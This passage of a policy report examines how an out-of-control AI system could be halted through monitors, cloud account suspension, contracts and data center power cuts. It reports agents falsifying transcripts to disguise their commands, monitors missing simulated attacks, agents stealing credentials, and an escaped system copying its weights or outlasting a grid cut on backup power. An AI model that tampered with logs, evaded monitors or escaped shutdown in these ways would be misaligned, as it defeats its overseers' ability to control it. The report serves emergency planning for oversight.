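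The rule also depends on the monitors. OpenAI says that its current system would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach, but it made that judgment in hindsight. Anthropic's published results are less encouraging. Its monitoring missed 20 of the 40 simulated attacks in all ten trials and caught only eight in every trial, according to Axios.

Agents may also interfere with the records that monitors read. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the evaluated transcripts. The changes were always small and made it look as if the agent had run a different command. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its monitors read. The two statements are hard to compare without knowing whether they refer to the same records.

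### What stops when a widely used model is withdrawn

OpenAI's rule covers internal work, where a false alarm wastes some research time. Withdrawing a model that the public uses is more disruptive. Chat windows, coding tools and other companies' products that rely on the model stop working, and agents stop partway through their tasks. Some customers can switch to another model within minutes, but others will have tested their systems only with the withdrawn one.

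Withdrawing a model would do the most harm in critical infrastructure. *Load-Bearing*, a paper by Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues that AI is becoming essential to managing the power grid, keeping transport safe and protecting communications networks. It contrasts a bank, where a faulty model might cause an unnecessary fraud alert, with a water or electric utility, where a failed AI control system could leave people without water or power. The utility would face much the same problem if a developer withdrew the model without notice.

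Pendleton and colleagues also expect AI to displace human workers gradually, leaving fewer opportunities for people to step in. The usual fallback in a shutdown is to run things by hand, which requires staff who still know how. AI and infrastructure also depend on each other, so in an extreme case, withdrawing a model that helps run the grid could disrupt power to data centers that have nothing to do with the emergency.

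The June shutdown was a mild test of a developer's ability to withdraw its own model. Anthropic described Fable 5 as deployed to hundreds of millions of people, but the model was three days old, so few organizations can have built anything essential on it. Anthropic's older models also stayed available. A model that utilities and hospitals had used for two years would be much harder to withdraw in an evening. The developer might not know who depended on it, because many users would be reaching it through another company's product.

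## How a cloud provider suspends a customer

A cloud provider can stop a customer's machines without the customer's consent. It does this through the control plane, the software that starts, stops and configures every machine the provider rents out. Carrying out a suspension takes minutes, but in most of the well-known cases the decision took days or weeks. Some of the exceptions were errors, as in May 2026, when an automated system at Google cut off a hosting company with three million users.

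### From a report to a halt

A suspension usually starts with a complaint, a government order or an alert from the provider's own monitoring. Google's categories of abuse include leaked credentials and keys, cryptocurrency alerts, malware and phishing. An AI agent that broke into other companies might trigger several of these alerts, but the provider might not realise that an AI was behind the intrusion.

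The provider then has to find the right account. A victim often knows only the time of an attack and the IP address it came from. The provider uses its logs to match these to a machine, and then to whoever rents that machine. It needs the time because cloud IP addresses move between customers.

One customer may have several accounts, so the provider also has to decide how much to suspend. Google's *Project suspension guidelines* describe the choices. Disabling one person's Google account stops a project (a group of cloud resources) only if that person is its sole owner. Suspending the project stops all the work in it, and suspending the billing account stops every resource attached to it.

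Before anyone acts, legal and safety staff should check what entitles the provider to suspend the customer, whether the customer is the culprit or another victim, and what else runs in the account. If they approve, engineers can proceed in this order:

1. Block new launches. Many customers use software that automatically replaces failed machines, and it would otherwise restart whatever the provider stops.
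2. Revoke credentials. Some temporary credentials stay valid until they expire, so the provider also has to block the actions they permit.
3. Isolate the network. The machines keep running but can't reach anything. Some cloud firewalls apply a new rule only to new connections, so engineers may have to cut existing ones separately.
4. Copy the evidence and stop the machines. Stopping a machine erases its memory, which holds the loaded weights and the agent's current work. It often erases the fast drives inside accelerator servers too.
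5. Lock the remaining disks so that investigators can examine them and nobody can restart the system from them.
6. Close the account.

A provider that needs to act quickly can skip most of this. When Google suspends a project, its workloads shut down, its users lose access and its owner gets an email explaining how to appeal.

Investigators have limited time to use the data that remains after a suspension. Google marks a project for deletion after nine months of suspension and fully deletes it about 30 days later, although it deletes some stored files much sooner. Microsoft may delete a customer's data if the customer hasn't dealt with the problem within 60 days. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, normally keeps data for 30 days after a contract ends, but doesn't promise this when it terminates a customer for cause. In an AI emergency, investigators would probably want the provider to keep the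 disks for longer than these periods.

### What the contracts allow

All three of the largest providers can suspend a customer immediately in an emergency under their standard terms.

| Provider and date of terms | Ordinary notice | Grounds for acting at once |
|---|---|---|
| AWS, June 2026 | None beyond the notice of suspension itself | Security risk, possible harm to AWS or its customers, legal liability, possible fraud, material breach, unpaid bills |
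| Google, October 2025 | 24 hours to correct a violation of the acceptable use policy | Protecting Google's services or customers, suspected intrusion, legal requirements, breach of the usage restrictions |
| Microsoft, March 2019, still posted in September 2026 | Notice before suspension, and at least 30 days for unpaid bills | A reasonable belief that immediate suspension is needed |

AWS may suspend a customer "immediately upon notice" if it reasonably determines that the customer's use "poses a security risk to the Services or any third party". This would cover an AI agent that attacks a hospital with no connection to AWS. AWS may also terminate the contract at once to comply with "requests of governmental entities". Because this doesn't require an order, officials could ask AWS to act before anyone had settled whether they had the power to compel it.

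Google's 24-hour period offers customers less protection than it appears to. Google may suspend a customer immediately for breaching its usage restrictions, which forbid violating the acceptable use policy. Read literally, this exception covers every case in which the customer would otherwise get 24 hours. The policy applies to AI agents. Google changed its payment and termination rules in September 2026, but a comparison by ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to companies' terms, shows no change to the emergency suspension section.

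Microsoft's terms are the most restrained. A suspension applies only "to the minimum necessary part of the Online Services" and lasts only as long as needed. If Microsoft couldn't tell which of a customer's machines was running a dangerous agent, the minimum necessary part might be all of them. The company's Product Terms also forbid customers to use its services to break into or disrupt other systems, or to try to.

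In January 2021, AWS suspended the social network Parler over posts that encouraged violence. Parler argued that AWS should have given it 30 days to fix any breach. A federal judge refused to order AWS to restore the service, partly because the contract also allowed AWS to suspend service immediately. AWS's current agreement still contains both the 30-day period and the right to suspend immediately.

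These are standard terms, however, and the largest customers often negotiate their own. Under Google's terms, a separately signed agreement takes precedence. AI developers' contracts to rent whole data centers could contain stronger protections against suspension, but these contracts are rarely public.

The standard terms also allow suspension but do not require it. A provider that wrongly suspends a customer risks little under the contract, because AWS accepts no liability for services being unavailable, and both AWS and Microsoft generally limit damages to about a year of the customer's payments. Losing a large customer's business would usually cost a provider much more, so fear of losing that business is more likely than the contract to deter a halt.

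### How the lease changes the provider's power

A provider's control over a machine depends on what the customer rents.

| Arrangement | What the provider can do | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted model, which the provider runs for the customer | Reject the customer's requests | The customer's agent may switch to a model elsewhere |
| Virtual machine | Isolate, copy or stop it through the control plane | Finding all the machines involved |
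| Bare metal, meaning a whole physical machine | Cut its network connection or power remotely | Copying its memory first |
| Cloud service bought through a reseller | Suspend the customer's account or the reseller's | Knowing who the customer is, and sparing the reseller's other customers |
| Colocation | Cut power or network to the customer's space and refuse entry | The provider has no login to the machines |

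A virtual machine is a computer defined in software that runs on a physical one, usually alongside other virtual machines. The provider's software runs underneath it, so the provider can copy its memory or stop it without the customer's password. On a bare-metal server, the customer's operating system normally runs directly on the hardware. The provider can still turn the server off through the server's separate small controller for remote management, but can't easily preserve what was in memory.

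If a customer bought its cloud service through a reseller, the reseller may be the one to call. A reseller of Google's cloud can suspend its own customers through a console or an automated interface, and Google says it suspends them itself only in rare cases. The reseller can also stop a project by disabling its billing, but it can't inspect the workload because Google's support staff will not give it access to the project.

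AWS can also bypass a reseller and suspend the accounts its customer uses. Contract language collected in Law Insider's *AWS Services Interruption Sample Clauses* lets AWS do this immediately and leaves the reseller to tell the customer. Under a Microsoft agreement for cloud services sold through resellers, Microsoft also keeps its own right to suspend and gives notice "when reasonable". A government could therefore go straight to the large provider, but the reseller might be the only company that knows who the customer is and how to reach them.

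In colocation, the operator has no control plane for the customer's machines, so its levers are physical: electricity, cables and doors.

### How long suspensions have taken

The cases below include deliberate suspensions and errors. None was a response to a dangerous AI system, but they involved the same kinds of controls.

| Date | Provider and customer | What led to it | Time before the halt | What followed |
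|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2021 | AWS and Parler | Posts encouraging violence, including after the attack on the US Capitol | Several weeks of complaints, then about a day's notice | Parler went offline and returned about five weeks later with another host |
| May 2024 | Google and UniSuper, an Australian pension fund | A setting that Google staff had left blank | Automatic deletion after a year, with no decision to halt | UniSuper's members began to regain access after about a week |
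| July 2025 | Microsoft and Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner part-owned by Russia's Rosneft | EU sanctions | Four days | Nayara went to court, and Microsoft restored service about a week later |
| September 2025 | Microsoft and Unit 8200 of Israeli military intelligence | A press investigation into mass surveillance | About seven weeks | Microsoft disabled some of the unit's services |
| May 2026 | Google and Railway, a hosting company | An automated action against many accounts | No known human decision | Google restored access within minutes, but recovery took until the next morning |

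Microsoft was slow to decide about Unit 8200 because it had to find out what its customer was doing. In August 2025, The Guardian and two partner publications reported that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. According to Tech Times' *Microsoft Removes Israel General Manager* (2026), the system held about 11,500 terabytes, mostly in the Netherlands. Microsoft opened an investigation with an outside law firm and announced in September that it would "cease and disable" services to the unit.

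The Guardian reported that the unit appeared to have moved the data out of the Netherlands by then, within days of the first story. A model's weights are far smaller than a surveillance archive, so an AI developer or an agent with the right access could copy them to another provider much faster. A public investigation or a long notice period would therefore be a poor way to begin an emergency halt.

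Microsoft suspended Nayara more quickly because it was responding to sanctions and didn't need to investigate how the refiner used its services. Nayara complained that Microsoft had cut it off from its own data and software, including employees' email, without consultation. Neither India nor the United States had imposed the sanctions, which shows that a provider may obey the law of a place where neither it nor its customer has its headquarters.

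Google's suspension of Railway's cloud account is the clearest evidence of how fast a suspension takes effect. Railway runs other firms' software, partly on Google's cloud, and has over three million users with about ten million services, according to TechRadar's *We are livid and still trying to get all the details* (2026). *Incident Report* (2026), a Hacker News discussion page, quotes Railway's timeline for May 19. Monitoring detected failures at 22:10 UTC, and the dashboard was returning errors a minute later. Staff identified the suspension at 22:19, contacted Google at 22:22, and had the account back by 22:29.

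The exact time of the suspension is uncertain. *Google suspended Railway's account, taking down their entire platform for hours* (Birchler, 2026) quotes Railway's report as putting it at 22:20, which is later than the failures the suspension caused. But there is no sign of a slow, staged shutdown.

Restoring the service took much longer, with Railway recovering fully at 07:58, nearly ten hours after the first alert, according to times given by webhosting.today (2026). Railway's own hardware and its machines at AWS kept running throughout, but customers could not reach them. Railway's network relied on systems at Google, so the outage spread to the other machines as stored network routes expired, according to *Incident Report* (Khanduri and De Arkland, 2026).

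If one of those machines had been running an AI model, the suspension at Google would have cut off the model's users without stopping the model. Someone checking from the outside might have wrongly concluded that the halt had worked. A reliable check would have to come from the company that controls the machine, which could, for example, confirm that it is off.

Google has not publicly explained why its system flagged Railway, according to InfoQ (2026). Letting software suspend accounts avoids the delay of a human decision, but false alarms then also take effect immediately. Railway could reach its account manager at Google directly. Most Google customers who appeal get an answer within two business days, which is a long time for a hospital or a water company to be offline because of a mistake.

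UniSuper's case shows why an emergency procedure should keep stopping a service separate from deleting it. When Google staff set up a private cloud for the fund, they left a field blank in an internal tool, so the tool gave the service a one-year term and the system deleted it when the term ended. CNews' *Данные пользователя за 25 лет пропали из облака Microsoft* (2026) describes this as the destruction of the fund's entire rented infrastructure, although Google's account limits it to one of several private clouds. UniSuper, which had more than 600,000 members, recovered with the help of backups, including some at another provider. In an AI emergency, such backups could be a problem because they might hold another copy of the weights.

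### What a provider can see

A cloud provider can suspend only a customer it has identified, and it usually knows much more about its machines than about what runs on them. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist, Egan and colleagues, 2024) examines this and proposes making providers intermediaries between AI developers and regulators. Providers would secure AI systems, keep records, verify what customers report and enforce rules.

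Providers already collect some of the necessary information for billing and maintenance. They know which accelerators a customer rents, how many and for how long. They can also measure how busy the machines are and how much data moves between them. According to Heim and colleagues, such records could help providers identify large training runs without access to a customer's code or data.

Simple arithmetic shows how useful rental records can be. An H100 can perform at most about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second at the precision commonly used for training. If a customer rents 10,000 of them for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, the most they can do is:

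10,000 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 8,640,000 ≈ 8.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations

The provider can therefore rule out a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the reporting threshold in a 2023 US executive order, without looking at the model. At a more realistic 40% of peak speed, the run would total about 3.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. But a customer could hide a larger run by splitting it between providers, because each would see only its own part.

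The method is much less useful for finding a dangerous system that is already trained, because the rental record for a single copy may look like that of any company running a chatbot. The provider could look for unusual network traffic, but encryption hides the contents. Some accelerators can also keep data encrypted while they process it, so even the machine's owner can't read it.

Contracts also restrict what providers may look at. AWS promises not to access customers' content except to provide or maintain its services or to comply with the law or a binding government order. Google reserves the right to review a customer's applications and data when it investigates a possible violation of its acceptable use policy. Google can see more when it runs the model itself. It uses automated classifiers to look for abuse and may keep suspicious prompts for up to 30 days.

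A provider can use its business records to check a suspicion about a customer without reading the customer's files, but it is harder to detect misuse from those records in the first place. Microsoft said it investigated Unit 8200 using its own business records, without accessing the unit's content. The records supported parts of the press reports about the unit's surveillance, including its use of storage in the Netherlands. But Microsoft began this investigation only after journalists had described the surveillance, and it later concluded that managers at its Israeli subsidiary had not been fully open with headquarters.

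Governments have considered making providers check who their customers are, as banks must. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed requiring cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and report when those customers trained large models. President Trump revoked the executive order behind the reporting requirement a year later. Identity checks would speed up an emergency halt, because the provider would already have a responsible person to call and might be able to link several accounts to one customer.

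But a verified name doesn't show who is using an account. *独家丨AWS、微软中国迎来「Claude封号潮」*, an article on the Chinese technology news site Leiphone, reports a wave of bans in September 2026 on Claude accounts obtained through AWS and Microsoft in China. Some of the banned accounts were registered in Singapore but attracted attention because of a Sunday that was a working day in China, where employers had swapped it for time off around a holiday. Usage records showed that the users were in China, presumably because the accounts were busy when offices in Singapore were closed.

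Identity checks are even weaker against an agent that steals credentials, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026. The provider would find a verified customer who knew nothing about the activity. Suspending that customer might stop the agent, but it would also harm the victim and leave the agent's other stolen accounts open.

### What else stops when a whole region fails

If a provider can't identify the right account, it could shut down an entire region, a group of data centers that it runs together. The AWS outage of October 20, 2025 gives some idea of the consequences. It began in the Northern Virginia region and disrupted Snapchat, Signal, the game Fortnite, Ring doorbells, and British banks and government services. A region's customers may be anywhere in the world, and their users often don't know that they depend on that region.

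AWS's summary of the incident traces it to DynamoDB, a database service that many of its other services use. Two copies of an automated program were updating DynamoDB's entry in the domain name system, which translates names into network addresses. One copy applied an outdated version of the entry and the other then deleted that version, which left DynamoDB without a usable address. AWS fixed this in about three hours. But the system that manages AWS's physical servers also relied on DynamoDB, and customers couldn't launch new machines normally until about 14 hours after the outage began.

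However, AWS said that virtual machines launched before the incident remained healthy, although some had network problems. An AI model on one of them could have kept running. Breaking a region's control plane would be a bad way to halt AI because it would disrupt thousands of companies, leave many of the accelerators running and damage the tools that engineers need to stop them.

A deliberate shutdown could avoid some of this harm. The provider could warn hospitals and emergency services, leave essential accounts running, stop accelerators while keeping ordinary servers on, and bring systems back in a sensible order. In other ways, a deliberate halt would be more disruptive, because it might have to last until investigators were satisfied, whereas after an accident everyone is trying to restore service. A high-impact outage costs a business an average of $1.85 million an hour, according to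 an estimate by the software company New Relic cited in *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026). A Microsoft outage in November 2026 affected police departments, schools and governments, as well as OpenAI (Haranas, 2026).

Shutting down a whole region could also fail to stop a dangerous system, because many companies set up their software to move to another region when one goes down. To prevent that, the provider would have to block the system's account in every region before the shutdown. But if the provider knows which account to block, it can usually stop the system by suspending that account alone, which keeps other customers in the region online.

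## Cutting the power to a data center

Disconnecting a data center from the electric grid usually doesn't stop its computers. Batteries take over within a fraction of a second, followed by diesel generators. On July 22, 2026, data centers in Northern Virginia using about 3,800 megawatts disconnected from the grid almost simultaneously and switched to their own supplies. A fast and complete power cut therefore depends on the building's operator.

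### From the transmission line to the rack

A large data center gets electricity at high voltage, often through its own substation, where transformers lower the voltage. Switchgear, a set of large breakers and switches, then divides the supply among buildings and rooms. Backup generators usually connect at the switchgear, on the site's side of the breaker that leads to the grid. The electricity then passes through an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), which keeps the computers running while the generators start, and reaches the racks through smaller breakers.

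The type of uninterruptible power supply (UPS) affects how easily someone can switch off the racks. *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*, from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), describes three designs. In a centralized design, each unit typically supplies 2 to 5 megawatts from a bank of batteries. In a decentralized design, units of 3 to 4 kilowatts sit in the racks. A rotary UPS has a flywheel that carries the load until a diesel engine starts.

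A 100-megawatt site would need 20 to 50 of the centralized units, or at least 25,000 of the small ones. If a rack has its own battery, opening the rack's breaker won't stop its computers until the battery runs out.

| Point in the supply | Who can normally open it | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Transmission line | The company that owns the line, sometimes on the grid operator's instructions | Backup power starts, unless a second line still supplies the site. Other customers may lose power |
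| Substation breaker for the site | The utility, or the data center if it owns the substation | The site leaves the grid and backup power starts |
| Main breaker of a building | The data center operator | Backup power starts in that building |
| Breakers between the UPS and the racks | The data center operator | The racks stop, unless they have their own batteries |
| Switch for one rack or machine | The data center operator or the owner of the machines | Only those machines stop |

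In an orderly shutdown, staff first stop the machines through software, much as a cloud provider does when it suspends a customer, and then open the breakers to the racks. They also have to disable the generators' automatic start. Otherwise, opening the main breaker to the grid causes the control system to start the generators, as any power failure would.

Many computer rooms also have an emergency power-off button, intended for fires and electrocution risks. It cuts power to the room, including the output of the UPS, and often stops the cooling. This takes seconds and requires no password. But one button usually covers only a room or a section of a building, so staff at a large site would have to press several. The sudden loss of power erases the machines' memory and can damage stored data.

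### Minutes on batteries, days on diesel

A site that uses 100 megawatts, including cooling, would need batteries holding about 8.3 megawatt-hours to run for five minutes (100 megawatts × 5/60 of an hour). Five minutes is an assumption, but a much longer time would be unusual, because the batteries only need to last until the generators start. If the generators fail to start, the site loses power within minutes.

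If they do start, the remaining time depends on fuel:

hours = stored fuel / (load × fuel used per unit of energy)

A liter of diesel contains about 10 kilowatt-hours of energy, and a large generator turns roughly 40% of it into electricity. Each megawatt-hour therefore takes about 250 liters. If the site stores 1.2 million liters, the calculation is:

1,200,000 liters / (100 MW × 250 liters per MWh) = 48 hours

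The amount of stored fuel is also an assumption, since operators rarely publish it. With half as much, the site would run for a day. Deliveries could keep it running indefinitely, but it would need about 20 tanker trucks a day if each carried 30,000 liters. A government that had cut the grid supply could therefore also stop the deliveries by blocking the road.

This would still leave the site with two days of backup power, and possibly much more. If the site cut its load to 5 megawatts, the same fuel would last 40 days, though the operator might have to move fuel between tanks because generators often have their own. Five megawatts can support a lot of inference. At the density of the Abilene site, it would be enough to run about 20 copies of a model that fills one rack.

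Network equipment runs on backup power too, so during those hours or days a dangerous system could keep acting and copy its weights to another site. If it had access to the building's systems, it might also learn of the grid cut from the alarms that power failures set off. Anyone who cuts the grid supply to stop such a system would therefore want to cut its network connection first.

Backup power doesn't always work as designed. Malik, a reporter who interviewed more than three dozen power specialists, found that rapid swings in AI computing wear out batteries, generators and cooling systems. Operators have sometimes had to replace batteries within months or even weeks. A data center financier told her that some sites run only about 80% of the time, although the industry plans for continuous operation. A grid cut might therefore stop a poorly built site within minutes, but officials couldn't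 know this in advance.

### Cooling

Accelerators turn almost all the electricity they use into heat. If the cooling pumps or fans stop, the chips first slow down and then switch off to prevent damage. In a densely packed rack, this can take minutes or less. Turning off the cooling is therefore another way to stop a site, and the company that runs the building can do it without logging in to anyone's machines.

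Outside authorities have less influence over cooling, because the generators normally power it too. Some sites evaporate water to remove heat, so a water utility could in principle stop them by shutting off the water, though on-site tanks would delay the effect. Overheating is also a crude way to halt computers, because some machines may keep running slowly while others fail, and the heat can damage equipment that investigators want to examine. An operator who can turn off the cooling can usually turn off the racks too, which is quicker and safer.

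Failures inside the building do stop AI computing, however. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* cites reports that the Stargate site in Abilene went offline for days at a time because of problems with power and cooling equipment. A data center can keep working through a grid failure, but it has fewer protections against failures of its own equipment.

### Sites with their own power plants

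Some data centers barely depend on the grid, because a large connection can take years and a gas turbine can arrive sooner. According to the research firm Cleanview, 59 data centers with a combined capacity of about 90 gigawatts plan to build their own power sources. Another firm, Occam Edge, counts 12 projects that would rely mainly on such sources, with 10.6 gigawatts of announced capacity. The energy investor Jigar Shah told Axios that many of these plans may never materialize.

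If a data center runs on gas turbines and has no grid connection, the gas supplier can cut off its main power source, but the electric utility can't. Gas is hard to store in large amounts, so the turbines would stop soon after someone closed the pipeline valve, unless they could also burn a liquid fuel. Once they stopped, the site would fall back on its batteries and diesel generators, just like a site that has lost the grid. In 2026, a smaller off-grid data center in Virginia ran on diesel when its gas turbines failed for 24 hours.

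The power source can also change after a site opens. xAI started Colossus 1 on mobile gas turbines and connected it to the grid later, so the electric utility, which at first could not cut any of the site's power, may now be able to cut some of it. If a site keeps its turbines after connecting, an outside authority would need both the electric utility and the gas supplier to act.

Officials have more influence before a data center is built, though refusing a permit can't stop a system that is already running. In New Mexico, the state's top land official rejected a gas pipeline for Project Jupiter, a 2.5-gigawatt Oracle campus that is part of Stargate. The rejection could contribute to a delay of several years.

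### What happened in Virginia

Northern Virginia has had three large, accidental tests of what data centers do when their grid supply is disturbed. PJM, which operates the grid in 13 states and Washington, D.C., published their dates and sizes. The data center counts come from a Wall Street Journal report reproduced in *The Tail Wagging the Dog* (alchristie, 2026).

| Date | Data centers | Load that left the grid | Trigger |
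|---|---|---|---|
| July 10, 2024 | About 70 | About 1,500 MW | A failed lightning arrester on a 230-kilovolt line |
| February 17, 2025 | About 40 | About 1,500 MW | A fault on a high-voltage line |
| July 22, 2026 | No published count | About 3,800 MW | A mechanical failure on a 230-kilovolt line |

In each case the data centers moved to backup power. NERC investigated the 2024 event and found that the data centers' own protection systems, not utility equipment, had disconnected all of the load.

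The failed arrester caused a short circuit, and the line's automatic controls then tried several times to restore service. This produced six short circuits in 82 seconds. Each lasted less than a tenth of a second, but the local voltage fell to between 25% and 40% of normal. A typical battery UPS covers such a dip and returns the load to the grid almost immediately. But some of the data centers also had controls that counted the dips and, after three within a minute, moved the whole site to backup power until someone reconnected it by hand.

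In the July 2024 event, the third dip came 16 seconds after the first. At that moment, about 1,260 megawatts of demand disconnected from the grid, and it stayed disconnected for hours. This is evidence that many large sites can run without the grid for much longer than their batteries would last.

Shalin Savalia, who works on data center power systems at AWS, describes the same sequence from inside the building in Power Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again* (2026). A switch operates, the batteries take the load, the generators receive a signal to start, and the facility "keeps computing without dropping a transaction", which is a success for its owner.

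Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events of this kind as evidence that backup power would frustrate a government order to cut the supply. The comparison is fair because the batteries and generators would respond to a deliberate cut in much the same way as to a short circuit. But the Virginia events don't show how long the sites could have run without being reconnected, because the grid was available again long before fuel became a problem.

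### The danger of dropping large loads at once

A power grid has to produce almost exactly as much electricity as its customers use at every moment. When a large load disappears, the generators have less to drive, so they speed up and the grid's frequency rises above its normal 60 hertz. Voltage also rises because less power is flowing through the lines. If either goes too high, it can damage equipment or cause power plants to disconnect, and the grid can then go from having too much electricity to having too little.

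In July 2024, grid frequency peaked at 60.047 hertz and took about four minutes to settle. Voltage rose to 7% above normal, and operators switched off equipment that supports it. NERC did not consider either value dangerous and was more worried about the effects as data centers grew. Mike Bryson, PJM's senior vice president of operations, asked what would happen if the loss were 3,000 or 5,000 megawatts.

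The July 2026 event partly answered him. At 7:56 a.m. the line failed, and 2,970 megawatts of data centers disconnected from the grid. This raised the voltage, which caused another 1,099 megawatts to disconnect. Demand in PJM's area fell from 99,984 to 96,205 megawatts, a drop of 3.8%. PJM cut generation and restored the balance within nine minutes, while NERC's standards allow 30. PJM reported no significant effect on reliability.

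The grid coped, but the second wave is a concern for anyone planning a deliberate shutdown. Ordering a few very large sites to disconnect could raise the voltage and push others onto backup power, even if nobody had told them to disconnect. A single site can already be large enough to matter, since Colossus 2's computers can draw nearly as much power as all the data centers that left the grid in July 2024 combined.

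The same problem would arise if a cloud company stopped all the accelerators in a region through its control plane, because their electricity use would fall just as suddenly. Anyone ordering a large halt, by whatever means, should therefore warn the grid operator first and stop the sites in stages. This would add a few minutes, but the delay is worth accepting if the alternative is a blackout that also reaches hospitals.

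Restarting has to be gradual as well. According to NERC, data centers that all reconnect at once could strain the grid with a sudden rise in demand, so their agreements with grid operators should limit how fast they return.

### Orders that move data centers off the grid

American authorities already have ways to make data centers use less grid electricity to prevent blackouts. All of them let a data center keep computing on its own power.

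The Energy Department's emergency orders under section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act are the most prominent of these measures. During Winter Storm Fern in January 2026, *Order No. 202-26-06* (2026) let PJM direct data centers and other large customers to run their backup generators. The department gave PJM similar authority for short periods in May, July, September and October.

The Department of Energy's *PJM Interconnection, L.L.C. Order No. 202-26-33A Regarding Backup Generation Resources* (2026), which covered a heat wave in early July, allowed PJM to use power from backup generators only as a last resort, when it had declared or was about to declare the highest level of energy emergency. At that level, utilities may cut off ordinary customers. The order exempted generators that serve hospitals, emergency call centers, air traffic control, defense sites and similar facilities.

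PJM came close to using the authority on the evening of July 2. At 5:01 p.m. the wholesale price of electricity reached $1,139 per megawatt-hour while demand was still rising, according to *The Record We Won't Know for Sixty Days* (kilovar1959, 2026), a grid commentator's blog post. PJM got through the day without cutting off customers. It now also has a standing written procedure for calling on standby generators, instead of improvising one in each heat wave.

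A data center that obeys such an order switches to its generators, as the Virginia sites did by accident, and keeps working while leaving more electricity for everyone else. The department has an incentive to encourage this, because it estimates that the country has more than 35 gigawatts of unused backup generation, according to T&D World's *Largest US Grid Operator PJM Triggers ‘Maximum Gen Alert’*. But this policy also makes cutting grid power a less effective way to stop AI, because a site that keeps its generators tested and fueled to help the grid is better prepared to keep running through a deliberate cut.

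Texas went further in 2025 with Senate Bill 6, which requires arrangements for cutting the load of large new customers, generally those that use at least 75 megawatts, when the state's grid operator, ERCOT, has to order outages. ERCOT can also tell large customers to reduce their use or switch to backup generators in an emergency. Of these tools, the law comes closest to a remote switch for a data center, but it still acts on the grid connection and is still meant to prevent a wider blackout.

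A separate Texas rule that took effect on August 1, 2026 requires large electricity users to stay connected during brief disturbances. NERC is preparing national standards for data centers, and PJM expects the requirements for staying connected to come in 2027. These rules should reduce accidental disconnections like the one in July, but they don't give anyone a new way to turn off the computers.

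### Why officials could not lawfully cut the power fast enough

Utilities know how to disconnect customers. NERC's standards require grid operators to have plans for manually cutting off load in an emergency, and the companies that own the lines can carry them out. But these plans are meant to protect the grid. If a data center pays its bills and there is no electricity shortage or threat to the grid's stability, operators have no obvious reason to use the plans to stop a dangerous AI system there.

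Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials could quickly and lawfully cut power to such a system. Their reasons include the difficulty of finding where the system is running, on-site backup power, and several legal and institutional uncertainties. They call cutting grid power "at best a weak backstop" to a court order.

A utility's records include a customer's address and meter readings but not whose AI model is running there, so they wouldn't reveal where a particular model is running. In a colocation building, cutting power would also affect every other tenant.

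Section 202(c) illustrates the legal uncertainty. It lets the Secretary of Energy require the "generation, delivery, interchange, or transmission" of electricity when a sudden increase in demand or a shortage of electricity or equipment creates an emergency. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Power Act* interprets this broadly, as discretion to require almost any temporary change in how the electricity system operates. A government lawyer could rely on that interpretation to justify disconnecting a data center.

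The data center's lawyer could reasonably respond that an AI system that has escaped its developer's control is not a shortage of electricity, and that the authority to require delivery of electricity doesn't obviously include the authority to forbid it. The 2026 orders don't settle the question, because they addressed real shortages and required generators to run. The government's case would be stronger if the AI system were attacking the grid itself, because grid operators could then use their ordinary emergency procedures.

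Federal and state authorities also share the regulation of electricity, and the states regulate retail customers, which include most data centers. In October 2026, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission rejected a PJM plan to let large data centers connect without arranging new generating capacity if they accepted power cuts before a grid emergency. T&D World reports that the commission rejected it partly because it would intrude on the states' authority over retail rates. If PJM can't arrange such cuts under a federal tariff, it is a poor candidate to carry out an AI shutdown, a much more drastic measure, without new legislation.

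Colgan and colleagues also criticize current policy proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how to carry out that decision. The Virginia events support this criticism. Even if Congress authorized the Energy Department to disconnect any data center, the 100-megawatt site in the example above would still run for two days on its generators. China's state-owned grid companies might face fewer legal obstacles, but backup generators would keep data centers running there too.

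A court order directed at the data center operator would avoid this problem, because the operator can open the breakers to the racks and keep the generators off. The judge could also limit the shutdown to particular rooms or machines. The remaining obstacle is the time it takes to identify the site, convince a judge and get the order to someone who can act on it. Officials could shorten this by preparing the documents and contact details in advance.

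### What energy regulation could do in advance

Large data centers need land, substations and power lines, and they can't quickly move to another country. Many also need a utility's approval before they can connect to the grid. Supporters of energy regulation as a safety measure argue that governments should find out what a site will be used for and set conditions at this stage, while the company still wants something from them.

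Some of the necessary records already exist or will soon. On October 9, 2026, federal regulators approved a PJM registry of customers that use 50 megawatts or more. It will include each site's location, its sources of capacity and how quickly its demand will grow. NERC's draft rules would cover sites with a connected load of 20 megawatts or more, and NERC has asked for details of their UPS settings and how they reconnect to the grid, according to Power Magazine. An emergency planner would also need to know who owns the machines, who rents them, how long the backup power lasts and whom to call at any hour.

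Asking electricity customers about their computing has precedent. Hydro-Québec, Quebec's public utility, has a separate rate for cryptocurrency mining and can charge customers differently if they mine after saying they would use the connection for something else. A similar rule could require data centers to report which large AI developers they serve.

Such reports would need frequent updates, because the company using a site can change, as it did at Colossus 1. A utility also has no expertise in judging which models are dangerous, so it would make more sense for the utility to collect the information and for another agency to interpret it.

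The PJM and NERC thresholds would not cover a 10-megawatt building, which is big enough to run many copies of a model. Strict conditions for grid customers could also encourage developers to build their own gas plants, whose power the utility could not cut. Regulators could reduce that incentive by applying the same conditions to gas connections and permits for on-site generators.

The most useful condition a regulator could set before connecting a large site is probably that the operator show its staff can stop a chosen group of racks, keep the generators from restarting them and leave the rest of the site running. The operator could repeat the test every year and give the results to the authorities that might order a shutdown. Existing sites might need new equipment, and Savalia warns that even the less ambitious changes needed to ride through grid disturbances can take several years. The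 requirement would not help with a site in another country or an operator that refuses to act. But if the operator is willing, or a court has ordered it to cooperate, the shutdown would not have to wait for the generators to run out of diesel.

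## Disconnecting a data center from the internet

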